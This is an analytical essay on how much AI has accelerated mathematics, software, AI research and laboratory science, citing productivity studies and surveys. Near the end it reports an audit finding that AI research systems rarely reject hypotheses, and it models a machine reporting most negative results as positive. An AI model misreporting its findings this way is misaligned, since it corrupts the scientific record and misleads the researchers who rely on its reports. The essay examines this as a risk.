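By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts two more solved since then, both with the help of AI. The other four, including P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, are still open, as is the Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions.

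A mathematician at this summer's international congress told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman" at what the profession now does (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). Bessis (2026), however, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the hard part of the job is sensing which theorem ought to exist and finding the right concepts for it. One of his own best theorems took only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries were right. For OpenAI's 4,000 problems, people had already done that part by deciding what to ask. The hypothesis space was also complete, since each statement was provable, refutable or neither.

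Individual mathematicians have seen a much smaller change in their own work. In May, Gowers watched a model produce PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical help from him (*A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, 2026). But Pixton (2026), another mathematician, wrote in August that AI mostly sped up his programming and his search for papers. Those tasks had never taken much of his time, so the overall effect was minor. He would benefit more from help in understanding mathematics, but AI had only just become a net help there.

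Understanding new results may become the bottleneck. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who absorbed their ideas could do all sorts of new things, some of them useful. People need far longer than three hours to absorb each paper. He acknowledges that AI models could do the understanding and applying as well, in which case the delay would largely disappear.

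### Software and AI research

Software also needs no laboratory, but somebody has to decide what a program should do, test it and get people to use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's article on their work, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

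Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the work behind a release is coding. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came out 1.3 times as fast, coding accounted for about 36% of that work. Even instant coding would then make releases come out less than 1.6 times as fast. But the 180% is the top of a range, and writing more code is not the same as coding faster, so the true share could be larger or smaller. The comparison also ignores the quality of releases, so it would miss any gains from teams that might use AI to put more into each version.

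AI research should be one of the first fields to benefit from AI, because the people who build the tools also use them heavily, but direct measurements are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has made AI research about 9% more productive, which would compound to a factor of 2.4 over ten points. The estimate is based on indirect evidence and counts how much researchers get done rather than how many key insights they have.

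Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work can be wrong. In a randomised trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on the tasks for which they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved so much that the 19% figure no longer applies to current practice, but the error of nearly 40 percentage points in the programmers' own estimates is harder to dismiss.

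### Laboratories and clinics

The best survey of laboratory scientists has the same problem. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. Nearly half used it every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. Google, which sells AI, produced the study with Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech.

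If scientists really save those seven hours from a 45-hour week, they can do the same work in 38 hours, an effort speedup of about 1.2. The speedup would be smaller if some of the saved time went to other duties, as it did when American agencies relaxed their paperwork requirements in the 1990s.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that making the early stages of research easier moves the bottleneck to later stages, such as testing and checking. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and AI raises its supply from ten to twenty, the backlog grows by ten each year and the number of results stays the same. The extra ideas help only if someone has the judgment to pick the better ten.

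Even unreliable designs are useful where tests are quick and can run side by side. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that about 11% of the proteins designed by its general-purpose GPT-6 models bound their targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that makes 20 at once has a 90% chance of at least one success. The failures use some materials but add almost no time.

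Binding is an early step towards a medicine, and nobody can run the later steps that way. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, to the first patient in a phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. A better reasoner might have picked a better molecule or designed a more efficient trial, but lungs scar slowly, so patients would still have to take the drug for long enough to show a difference.

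### New kinds of waste

AI may also make research less efficient. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and papers that built on the same AI-assisted work engaged with one another 22% less.

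AI probably explains only part of the gains for individuals, since ambitious scientists with good funding are likely to take up new tools first. The narrowing of research topics is small, but it resembles the streetlight effect in the search for disease genes, because AI needs data and so draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of it. Most of the papers predate today's language models, which can work on a subject without a large dataset about it.

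In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI increases the production of papers, which was not what held science back. They compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a tollbooth. AI can even slow progress, because each faulty paper takes up the time of the people who must check it. One common fault is leakage, in which information from the test data slips into a model's training and makes its predictions look better than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor have compiled reports of such errors affecting hundreds of papers in about thirty fields. They also worry that good predictions will let scientists keep a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could improve their forecasts by adding more circles to the planets' paths, and AI would have helped them do this faster while they kept the wrong theory.

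Narayanan and Kapoor made their argument in 2025, before the breakthroughs in mathematics, which are hard to describe as mere production. In mathematics, a proof checker can check proofs as fast as they arrive. Their argument is stronger in the laboratory sciences, where checking a result takes another experiment and journals rely on the same overworked reviewers as before.

Those sciences also depend on researchers' willingness to drop bad ideas. A 2026 audit found that AI systems that do research rarely reject a hypothesis. People also hold on to bad ideas, but the share of positive results in registered reports suggests that more than half of scientists' hypotheses fail in a fair test.

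Ioannidis's formula shows how much information such a habit can destroy. In the example with 100 real causes of a disease among 1,100 candidates, fair testing at 80% power gives positive findings that are true 62% of the time. If a machine runs the same experiments but reports nine-tenths of its negative results as positive, it will report 98 real causes and 905 false ones. A positive finding is then true about 10% of the time, compared with the 9% chance each candidate had before the experiments.
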